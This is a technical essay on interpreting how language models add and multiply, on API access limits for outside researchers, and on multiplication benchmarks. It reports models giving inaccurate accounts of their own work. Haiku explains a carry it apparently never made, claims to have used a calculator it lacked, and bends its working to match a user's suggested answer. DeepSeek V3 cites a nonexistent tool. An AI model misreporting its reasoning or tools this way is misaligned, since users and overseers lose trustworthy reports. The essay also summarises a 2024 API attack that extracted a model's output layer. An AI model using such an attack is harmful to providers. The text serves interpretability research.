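The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also fires in texts without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Haiku predicted that the period would end at minute 45. The feature also fires in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the volume number plus 1959 gives the year, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

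The swap confirms that the feature helps set the last digit. But the swap can't show whether the feature also affects the tens digit, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. The feature for 6 and 2 would be a better replacement because 6 + 2 doesn't carry. Haiku should then write 1998 if the original feature only sets the last digit, and 1988 if it also supplies the carry.

The closest these papers come to multiplication is the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9. When other features indicate that the expression has further steps, the 4 + 5 features also feed into later features that use the 9 as an intermediate result. But 9 × 3 is a single entry in the times table, so it doesn't require adding columns or carrying between them.

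A brief search in October 2026 found no attribution graph of a multi-digit product, but the search was too narrow to rule one out. One of the closest matches, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), includes a graph for a problem about divisibility in different number bases. That graph traces why the model writes "Wait" and backtracks, which has little to do with how it calculates.

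### What Haiku writes about its arithmetic

After Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got there. It described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph for this longer prompt had the same features as before. So the explanation is partly right, since Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9, but the carry seems to be made up.

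Lindsey and colleagues think this happens because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic separately. That seems likely. The evidence against a carry isn't conclusive, though, because the error nodes could hide one.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three cases in which Haiku wrote out its working. In one, the problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that Haiku did use the square root of 64. In the other two, the problem required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't work out directly. In one of these, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, but the researchers acknowledge that their method could have missed one.

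In the other case, the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Haiku's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8, although the true value is about 0.755. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved its answer away from 0.8. Changing the user's suggestion changed Haiku's working to match, but it gave the square root of 64 as 8 whatever the user suggested.

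A developer could run a similar test on written multiplication by suggesting a wrong product for 47 × 36 and checking whether the model changes its partial products to fit. If it did, the written steps would be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

### The problem with fixed attention

An attribution graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention heads moved it. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options, but didn't show how the model chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this made the graphs "essentially useless".

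The gap matters little for 36 + 59, because each number is a single token and the model needs information from both at the equals sign. Longer numbers take up several tokens, so attention may have to bring together different pairs of digits for each column, as it does in Bai and colleagues' network.

How much a graph would miss depends on how the attention heads work. The heads in Bai and colleagues' network seem to choose digits mainly by position, so a graph of that network would still show which digits reach which column and would leave out only how the heads find them. A graph would miss much more of the multiplier that Mehta and colleagues' coding agent wrote by hand, because it multiplies inside its attention weights. Fixing those weights would turn them into unexplained constants, so the graph would show the first factor's digits adding up to the right number without showing any multiplication.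 A production model could be anywhere between these two.

Researchers still use fixed attention, for example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). But a partial remedy has existed since July 2025, when Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke down the attention scores themselves. A head's score for attending from position $q$ to position $k$ is a product of the residual stream at both positions. If each residual stream is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

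$$\mathbf{x}_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,\mathbf{u}_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j+\text{bias and error terms},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of the features at $q$ and $k$, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are their directions. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

They also measured how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph. To do this, they replaced the transcoder with features of the residual stream at every layer, so the influences passing through the MLPs are no longer linear. The method also doesn't fully explain why a head attends more to one position than another, since positions compete for attention.

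In one example from Kamath and colleagues, Haiku says yes when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23 and no when asked whether 18 + 6 = 23. At the 23, features for numbers spaced 5 apart interact with the features for the 5 or the 6. Some attention heads attend more strongly when the two agree, others when they conflict. Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that Haiku first worked out the sum. They intervened on a similar question about the colour of a banana, but report only observations for the sum.

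A model may therefore be able to check a product without calculating it. To find out how the model multiplies, a developer should trace prompts that make it produce the answer.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to explain attention scores, by splitting the space in which heads match tokens into a few interpretable components.

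### Intermediate results in newer Claude models

A paper from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), does report intermediate results in arithmetic, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation at layer $\ell$ affects what the model writes now or later. The lens averages this effect over many positions and a thousand prompts:

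$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t,$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write.

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was told to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers the rest of the word being copied. Over many trials with different expressions, the target ranked first in a substantial fraction of cases when the model was told to think about it, and almost never when it wasn't.

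So a production model can hold an intermediate result for a short calculation without writing it down. But the readout doesn't show how the model got from 3² to nine, and the standard lens covers only words that are single tokens. The lens could also miss a partial product that the model recalls, because recalling simple facts doesn't depend on these representations, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. The model might have used 7 × 6 = 42 while computing 47 × 36 even if 42 never appeared in the lens.

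### How a developer could trace 47 × 36

The developer would first need a model that reliably gets two-digit products right without tools or hidden reasoning. If the model writes 1692 as several tokens, each token needs its own graph.

The next step would be to run all 10,000 products of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot every active feature. This is worth doing because examples from ordinary text can mislead. When Ameisen and colleagues judged features by such examples alone, they mistook the 6-and-9 lookup feature for one representing sums ending in 5. In the multiplication plots, a feature for the product's rough size should form a curved band. A feature for the memorised product 47 × 36 should appear as a single dot, or two if it also fires for 36 × 47. A feature for the partial product 4 × 6 should depend only on the tens digit of one number and the units digit of the other.

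Pairs of prompts would then help to separate features that are usually active together.

| Compared with 47 × 36 = 1692 | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 47 + 36 = 83 | Both numbers | The operation |
| 94 × 18 = 1692 | The answer | Both factors |
| 48 × 34 = 1632 | The last digit | The digits that produce it, now 8 × 4 |
| 43 × 39 = 1677 | The column sum in the tens, 45 | The carry into the tens, 2 instead of 4 |

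A rough-size path like the one for addition, combined with the last digit alone, wouldn't be precise enough to determine the product. If it estimated each factor only to within 1, the product could lie anywhere from 1610 to 1776, which leaves 17 candidates ending in 2. The developer should therefore look for more precise features, such as those for the last two digits, column totals or carries.

Swapping one set of features for another would help considerably in telling the methods apart. Suppose the model has lookup features for 7 × 6 when computing 47 × 36 = 1692, and the developer replaces them with those for 7 × 8, taken from 47 × 38. If the features only set the last digit, the answer should end in 6 and stay close to 1692, so the model should write 1696 or 1686. If they supply the whole partial product, the answer should rise by 56 − 42 = 14, to 1706.

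To test the carry, the developer could copy the suspected carry features from 43 × 39 into 47 × 36. The tens column would then total 45 + 2 = 47, and the model should write 1672. Copying the column total would give the same answer, because the tens column sums to 45 before the carry in both problems. Repeating the test with 43 × 29 would show which value the features represent, since its tens column has a sum of 42, a carry of 2 and a total of 44. The model should write 1672 if the features represent the carry and 1642 if they represent the total.

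Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect. That is reasonable for exploring, but a confirmatory test should fix the layers and the predicted answers in advance, cover a few hundred products, and include equally large changes to unrelated features as a control. The developer should run each intervention twice, once with attention fixed and once with attention allowed to change, and trace the attention scores wherever the results differ.

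Finally, the developer should report how much of the calculation remains unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score gives partial credit for explaining the inputs to the most important nodes. One of their example graphs, from a smaller model, has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. For multiplication, a separate score for each digit or token of the answer would be more useful than an overall score. If most of the input to the features for the tens digit came from error nodes, the developer might have explained the 16 and the 2 in 1692 but not the 9.

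## What a closed API allows and prevents

Outsiders can't run these tests on Claude because they don't have its activations. They normally reach a production model through an application programming interface (API), which takes text and returns text, sometimes with a few numbers about it. The parameters and activations stay on the provider's servers, so outsiders can measure how well such a closed-weight model multiplies and see where it goes wrong, but they can't examine how it calculates its answers.

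### Which method needs which access

In the table, fine-tuning means the provider trains a copy of the model on a customer's examples and lets the customer query that copy. The last two columns assume the tester can also get log probabilities for any text.

| Method | Text only | A few log probabilities | Log probabilities of supplied text | Fine-tuning | Activations | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
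| Accuracy tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digit swaps | Answers only | Likely digits | Yes | Answers only | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring of supplied working | No | Rarely | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Probes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patching | No | No | No | No | If the tester can replace them | Yes |
| Attribution graphs | No | No | No | No | Only with gradients | Yes |

A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token. It is close to a logit, but the conversion from logits to probabilities subtracts an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. That rules out an exact copy of Bai and colleagues' digit-swap measurement, which compared the logit of one digit across two problems. Within a single prompt, the model subtracts the same amount for every token, so

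$$\log P(x)-\log P(y)=\text{logit}_x-\text{logit}_y.$$

A tester can measure how far a swap moves the model from one answer digit towards another, as long as the API returns both digits.

With text alone, the tester would have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model gives a digit a probability of 50%, 400 samples estimate that probability with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A digit with a probability of 0.1% would probably not appear in those samples.

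Scoring supplied working means measuring the probability a model assigns to text that someone else wrote, such as the first line of a long multiplication. If the API returns only a short list of likely tokens, the tester needs a separate request for each token of the text, and each token must be on the list returned. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, scored supplied working on two open Qwen models but tested the closed models only on accuracy.

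Fine-tuning is more useful than the table suggests. A tester could use it to try implicit chain of thought on a production model, removing the written steps over several rounds of training. If the model then multiplied correctly without writing out the steps, the tester would know that it can learn to do so, but not how the original model multiplies.

Attribution graphs need the most access to the model. Training a transcoder requires a huge number of activations, and tracing one feature's influence on another requires either the weights or gradients, which measure how a small change at one point in the network affects another point.

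### The same answers by different routes

Suppose two networks multiply two-digit numbers without error. Network A splits the second factor into tens and units, and network B splits the first. Balter and colleagues give both splits of 47 × 36 as examples of common strategies, A's for long multiplication and B's for what they call distributive decomposition.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
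| First stored number | 47 × 6 = 282 | 40 × 36 = 1440 |
| Second stored number | 47 × 30 = 1410 | 7 × 36 = 252 |
| Answer to 47 × 36 | 1692 | 1692 |
| Answer to 47 × 38 | 1786 | 1786 |
| Answer to 47 × 36 with the first stored number copied from 47 × 38 | 1786 | 1772 |

Both networks always give the right answer, so no multiplication problem can distinguish them. If they are also equally confident in every digit, their log probabilities match too. Their answers differ only when someone changes a stored number. For example, if a number stored while computing 47 × 38 is copied into the computation of 47 × 36, network A adds the copied 47 × 8 = 376 to 1410 and answers 1786. Network B adds the copied 40 × 38 = 1520 to 252 and answers 1772.

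Real networks can differ even more than this. Column totals can be read from Bai and colleagues' trained network but are absent from Mehta and colleagues' hand-written one, yet both networks got every test problem right. An outsider who gave them the same four-digit problem would expect the same answer from both, apart from the order of the digits.

Response times don't help much either. An ordinary transformer runs all its layers for every token, whatever procedure those layers carry out.

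A model's answers can still rule out a procedure. A model that gets nearly all four-digit products right can't be combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, since the middle digits would be wrong. Its mistakes can narrow the possibilities further, because different procedures tend to fail on different problems. This evidence is weakest for the models that multiply best, because they make the fewest mistakes.

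*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which compares forms of access for AI audits, argues that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query a model and see its outputs. The paper counts it as an advantage that such tests work the same way whatever is inside the model. This is useful for measuring accuracy, but it is a problem for anyone looking for a circuit, because the circuit is inside the model.

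### Obstacles to a clean test

Even a simple accuracy test can go wrong if the tester doesn't know what the provider runs behind the API. The provider settings mentioned here are from 2025 and change often, so a tester should check them against the current documentation.

Many production models write out reasoning before they answer, and the provider may hide it. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically returned a summary of this reasoning instead of the full text. Researchers can use the token count to check whether a model reasoned before answering, because providers also charge for hidden tokens. Turning reasoning off is better, but some models, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, didn't allow this.

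Tools are easier to exclude through an API than in a chat app. In 2025, the three companies' APIs ran code only if the request enabled it, whereas a chat app could run code without being asked. Tests of arithmetic without tools should therefore use the API, although the tester still has to trust the provider's description of how the API handles requests.

The tokenizer may be secret too. OpenAI has published tokenizers for many of its models, but in 2025 Anthropic offered only a count of the tokens in a text. If the count for the answer 1692 is two, the tokens could be 169 and 2, or 1 and 692. The model must work out the carry from the units column in the first forward pass to produce 169, but needs only a rough estimate of the product to produce 1. The number of layers is usually secret as well.

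Providers may also update a model without changing its name. A tester who runs 47 × 36 one week and 47 × 38 the next may be comparing two different models. Testers can reduce this risk by using dated model versions, running both problems in each pair together, and repeating a fixed set of problems throughout the test.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, even with random sampling turned off. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. If 8 and 9 are almost equally likely as the tens digit, such a small change can determine which one the model outputs. In 2025, Anthropic warned that outputs were not fully deterministic even at its lowest randomness setting, and OpenAI promised only to try to make outputs repeatable.

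Log probabilities would show near ties between tokens, but access to them varies by provider and model. In 2025, OpenAI's API returned up to 20 per position for models that answered without reasoning, Google's returned a short list for some Gemini models, and Anthropic's returned none. Twenty is enough if each token is a single digit, but GPT-4's tokenizer has 1,110 number tokens, so a list of 20 would omit most of them.

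### What researchers recovered in 2024

An API can reveal more than its provider intends. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary API access to recover the complete output layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The output layer is the matrix that converts the final residual stream vector into a logit for each token. They found that this vector has 1,024 entries in ada and 2,048 in babbage, and they also worked out its exact length in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's output layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make the attack harder.

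The output layer wouldn't reveal how a model multiplies, because it runs only after the calculation is over. It turns a vector that already encodes "9 comes next" into a high logit for the token 9. Networks A and B could have identical output layers. The length of the vectors wouldn't reveal the method either, since we can't even infer the number of layers from it.

The recovered matrix is also ambiguous, or as Carlini and colleagues put it, known only "up to symmetries". If $W$ is the output layer and $\mathbf{h}$ the final vector, then for any invertible matrix $G$

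$$W\mathbf{h}=(WG^{-1})(G\mathbf{h}).$$

An observer who sees only logits can't distinguish $W$ and $\mathbf{h}$ from the transformed pair on the right. A pattern such as the pentagonal prism in Bai and colleagues' network might therefore appear stretched or skewed, unless further knowledge of the architecture narrows the choice of $G$.

### Who can see the activations

The only arithmetic circuits published so far for a production model come from its developer. Anthropic had Haiku's weights and activations, and it published the circuit for 36 + 59 without releasing either.

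A developer can also offer structured access, which lets outside researchers run certain experiments under the developer's control. Anthropic has tried a version of this by giving an external safety researcher employee-level access to its models.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei went further by committing the company to give independent evaluators such access. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. These evaluators work inside the company and mainly assess safety, so any access to activations would be for that purpose.

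Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA doesn't say whether that access includes activations, but it does say the model's architecture is off limits, which would make it hard to describe a circuit in terms of layers and attention heads.

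OpenAI named four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes source code, training data and model checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, so access to one could mean having its weights. For two of the assessors, however, the published terms describe something closer to an API:

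- Apollo Research can send queries to checkpoints from different stages of training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also see the available reasoning from training runs, which would at least solve the problem of hidden working.
- METR can sample outputs from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

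A third assessor, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The fourth, the interpretability company Goodfire, almost certainly does get activations. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it will "analyze model internals". *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Goodfire's access includes internal signals during training. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire announced. Goodfire's task is to monitor training and find unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It plans to publish some findings, but there's no sign that they will cover arithmetic.

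Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say OpenAI's programme falls far short of the employee-like access Altman promised. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Access also doesn't guarantee publication. According to METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. A multiplication circuit would probably be less sensitive, since Anthropic published the one for addition.

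### Reasons for and against opening models up

Developers have good reasons to keep weights private. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. Competitors would also get the results of very expensive training for free. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues more generally that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system. Anthropic similarly says it keeps some safety information from the public because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

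Each outside organisation with access is also another target for attackers. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs, because access to its weights, activations and gradients lets them attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. It also says auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model can miss risks that arise earlier, while the company is already using the model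 internally.

Most of this debate is about dangerous behaviour, but outsiders could study multiplication with much less than the weights. For example, a developer could offer a patching service where a researcher submits two problems and chooses a token position and an approximate depth in the network. The developer would do the patching on its own servers and return only the new answer. Researchers could run the carry test with 43 × 39 and 47 × 36 without seeing any activations. The developer would still need to limit the number of queries and the detail of the results, since the 2024 attack recovered parameters from outputs that had seemed harmless.

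## Accuracy and written working in production models

Outsiders can measure a model's accuracy even through an API that returns only text. Balter and colleagues did so for multiplication in several production models, and in most of them accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer. The one model that stayed accurate wrote at least ten times as much text as the others.

### Arithmetic load

The benchmark has 10,000 multiplication problems. Each one comes as text, as an image and, where possible, as audio, so differences between formats can't come from the numbers themselves. To rank the problems by difficulty, Balter and colleagues define the arithmetic load as

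$$C=d_{\text{total}}\times d_{\text{non-zero}},$$

where $d_{\text{total}}$ counts all the digits in both factors and $d_{\text{non-zero}}$ counts only those other than zero. For 47 × 36 the load is 4 × 4 = 16. For two four-digit numbers without zeros it is 8 × 8 = 64.

The load is a rough stand-in for the number of partial products. If the two factors have $s$ and $t$ non-zero digits, there are $st$ non-zero partial products, and Balter and colleagues show that $st\le C/4$, with equality when the factors have the same length and no zeros, as with the 16 partial products of a four-digit problem. For other factors, $C/4$ can be well above the number of non-zero partial products. A seven-digit number times a single digit also has a load of 64 but needs only seven partial products, and 4000 × 3000 has the same load as 47 × 36, although the first has one non-zero partial product and the second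 has four. Still, more complicated measures that count carries predicted accuracy only slightly better than the load.

### The accuracy curves

For each model and format, Balter and colleagues fitted a logistic curve,

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 C)}}.$$

For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with typed digits, $\beta_0$ is 11.0759 and $\beta_1$ is −0.1614. At a load of 64, the sum $\beta_0+\beta_1C$ is 11.0759 − 10.3296 = 0.746, which gives an accuracy of 68%. For the older GPT-4o, the sum at the same load is 7.4068 − 8.9472 = −1.540, which gives 18%. The table shows the results of this calculation for all six models with fitted curves, using factors of equal length without zeros.

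| Model (typed digits) | 3 × 3 digits (load 36) | 4 × 4 digits (load 64) | 5 × 5 digits (load 100) | Load at 50% accuracy | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 68% | 0.6% | 69 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 18% | 0.1% | 53 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.20 | 98% | 67% | 3% | 70 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 21% | 0.3% | 53 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B (open) | 86% | 18% | 0.3% | 51 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | 97% | 72% | 8% | 74 | 0.38 |

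These percentages are points on fitted curves, and the measured accuracy on four-digit problems could differ somewhat. The digit patterns the paper lists stop at three digits, which only reaches a load of 36, so it's unclear which problem shapes make up the upper part of each curve. The larger Qwen model comes out slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, but its curve also fits its data worst.

Balter and colleagues suggest that errors may simply accumulate. If each elementary operation fails independently with probability $p$, a calculation with $N$ operations succeeds with probability $(1-p)^N$. But accuracy falls much more slowly under this formula than in the fitted curves. If $N$ grows in proportion to the load and GPT-5.4 gets 68% right at load 64, the formula predicts 80% at load 36 and 55% at load 100, whereas the fitted values are 99% and 0.6%. Accuracy seems to collapse over a fairly narrow range,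 which would make more sense if the model's method worked up to a certain size and then failed.

The format of the problem mattered less than its size. For GPT-4o, writing the numbers as words left the load at 50% accuracy unchanged at 53. Images of number words lowered this load the most, from 69 to 61 for GPT-5.4 and from 70 to 51 for Grok 4.20. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so a model can read a problem correctly and still be worse at solving it than when it is typed in digits.

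### Gemini 3.1 Pro and long written working

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors in any format up to a load of 100, the limit of the original test. It took more than an hour per format, while the other models took minutes, and it produced at least ten times as many output tokens as they did. When Balter and colleagues extended the test to a load of 400, its accuracy began to decline only at around 360. For example, 1632178320 × 5683473970 has a load of 360 and 81 non-zero partial products.

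The extra tokens suggest that Gemini wrote out intermediate steps to reach these answers. If so, the result shows how well it can carry out a long written procedure, which it could do even if it couldn't multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out steps. Running the same model with and without written working would separate the two abilities. Balter and colleagues don't say they prohibited written working, so the other models may have written out some steps too.

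Column multiplication of the ten-digit example takes about a hundred digits of working before the final addition, because the second factor has nine non-zero digits and each produces a row of up to 11 digits. Reasoning models seem to write far more. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. In the same tests, models with little or no reasoning did very well on addition but poorly on multiplication.

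Some of this length probably goes into checking, which long calculations need. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a process that checks each step, keeps the first version that passes and retries the rest. To guarantee a correct result with probability $1-\delta$ after $N$ steps, even if no later step repairs a mistake, the error rate $\alpha$ among the accepted steps must satisfy

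$$\alpha<1-(1-\delta)^{1/N}.$$

For 90% accuracy with 81 partial products, the per-step error rate $\alpha$ has to stay below 0.13%, or about one error in 770 steps, without counting errors in the additions. A model that corrects its mistakes can initially make more errors and still reach that target.

Liu and colleagues also gave eight open reasoning models additions and multiplications of numbers with one to ten digits, in base 10 and base 7, with 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once. Suppose two models both get half of their first attempts right. A model with a 50% chance on every problem will solve practically all of them within 32 attempts, while a model that always solves the same half will still have solved only that half. The first pattern suggests random slips, and the second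 suggests a method that doesn't work on some problems. Anyone with API access can make this comparison.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stay above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, while smaller models collapse at four digits and all of them fail at 15. Two eight-digit factors without zeros have a load of 256, where all six fitted accuracy curves are close to zero. The frontier models probably do so much better than those curves because they write out longer working, though the models also differ.

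*LLM Mental Math* (2025) informally tests models on seven problems, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, with five attempts at each. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 attempts right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, even though the hardest problem has a load of 324, below the point where Balter and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy decline.

This check is anecdotal. The hardest problem multiplies such a striking pair of numbers that their product may have been in the models' training data. The update contrasts the perfect scores with results from May 2025, when no model solved that problem. But the earlier run compared answers with a rounded value, so it may have marked correct answers as wrong. The models could also write out their working. DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had used a "reliable computational tool", but it had no such tool.

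### Products without written working

In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) told GPT-5.2 to answer with only the integer and tested every pair of factors in order of size. The model got all 15,876 products of numbers from 1 to 126 right and made its first error at 127 × 82.

Sato calls this limit the zero-error horizon. The measure is strict because a single mistake sets it, and it doesn't show how quickly accuracy declines beyond that point. The open model Qwen2.5-72B has a horizon of only 42 but gets 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right. The horizon also depends on the wording of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts that asked for the same thing.

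Memory could account for much of this range, since a large model could memorize 15,876 products. Sato checked whether the Qwen2.5 models do better on problems that occur more often in C4, a large collection of web text. The correlation between frequency and correctness fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest, which Sato takes as a sign that larger models rely less on memory.

Part of this decline is a statistical effect of the largest model making so few errors, only 141 in 9,801 problems. Even if it had missed exactly the 141 rarest problems, the correlation could have reached only about 0.2. The smallest model got 45% wrong, so its correlation could have reached about 0.86. As a fraction of these maximums, the correlation fell by less than half.

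Multiplying four-digit numbers is a better test because there are too many products to memorise. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) used 1,000 such problems. They switched off reasoning, showed the model ten solved examples and started its reply with "Answer:" so that it had to give the product immediately.

The open model Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the problems right when run locally. Neither memory nor a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit could plausibly produce that result. The network must somehow determine the middle digits within its forward passes, and because the model is open, researchers could use probes and patching to find out how. That would bring the search for a multiplication circuit much closer to production models than studies of single-token products in Llama 3 have.

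Baherwani and colleagues also tested meaningless filler tokens, such as a fixed list of animals or a sequence of numbers, placed between the question and the answer. Across three tasks and 13 frontier models, filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, although some kinds lowered it. The researchers credit Ryan Greenblatt with showing in 2025 that recent frontier models can benefit from filler, including repetitions of the question, without special training.

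The extra positions may give the network more room to calculate, much like the spaces between digits in Satariyan and colleagues' small transformer, but that can't fully explain why filler helps. When Qwen3-235B multiplied without any solved examples, filler still helped even after the researchers blocked the filler positions from drawing on anything earlier in the prompt. Those positions had no access to the factors, so they couldn't have been calculating the product. Testers comparing models without written working should therefore keep the whole prompt fixed, including text that seems irrelevant.

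### Which procedure a model prefers to write

Balter and colleagues also asked which method a model would choose if it did write out its working. They considered columns, decomposition (47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36) and rounding (49 × 51 = 50² − 1). For each method they wrote several short openings, such as one that proposes to start with the ones digits. They then measured how likely the two Qwen models were to produce each opening after seeing the problem. The score is the average loss per token,

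$$\ell(h)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid \text{problem},\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens of the opening for method $h$. From this they subtracted the loss for a neutral opening that only promises to solve the problem step by step. A lower result means that the model finds the opening more natural. For typed problems, the results were as follows.

| Opening | Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
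|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | −0.51 | +1.47 |
| Rounding | −0.44 | +1.88 |
| Columns | −0.44 | +2.34 |

Decomposition had the lowest loss of the three methods in both models, but in the smaller one its lead was only 0.06, which makes each token about 6% more likely on average. All the openings were very unlikely. The smaller model's loss of 7.02 for decomposition corresponds to an average probability of about 0.09% per token, so it would hardly ever begin an answer this way. In the larger model, all three methods had a higher loss than the neutral opening.

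Balter and colleagues designed each test problem so that one of the three methods needs the fewest steps. The opening with the lowest loss matched that method in 34.0% of typed problems for the smaller model and 28.5% for the larger one. A model that always had the lowest loss on the decomposition opening would match in about a third of problems. Rewording the openings changed the match rates by only a few percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that the test measures more than familiar wording. But match rates this close to chance would change little even if wording were all that mattered.

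The researchers also gave each model a correct intermediate step and a similar incorrect one. The models assigned a higher probability to the correct step in 98% to 100% of cases. This suggests they can recognise a correct step in any of the three methods, but it doesn't show which method they would choose. Even a clear preference for one method would only be evidence about what the model writes, which can differ from what it computes, as it did when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition.

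### Fine-tuning and the proposed router

If a model already chooses a suitable method for each problem, forcing it to use one method throughout should make it worse. Balter and colleagues tested this with adapters, small additions to the weights that can be trained without changing the rest of the model. They trained three adapters for each model, one per method, on about a thousand artificial examples of written working. They then compared each adapted model with the original on 144 new problems, for a total of 432 comparisons per model.

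| | Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that became right | 1 | 4 |
| Right answers that became wrong | 113 | 117 |

Without adapters, the two models got 49% and 58% of these problems right, so the adapters turned about half of the previously correct answers into wrong ones. Balter and colleagues conclude that each model has a well-tuned internal "router" that picks a method better than any single adapter can.

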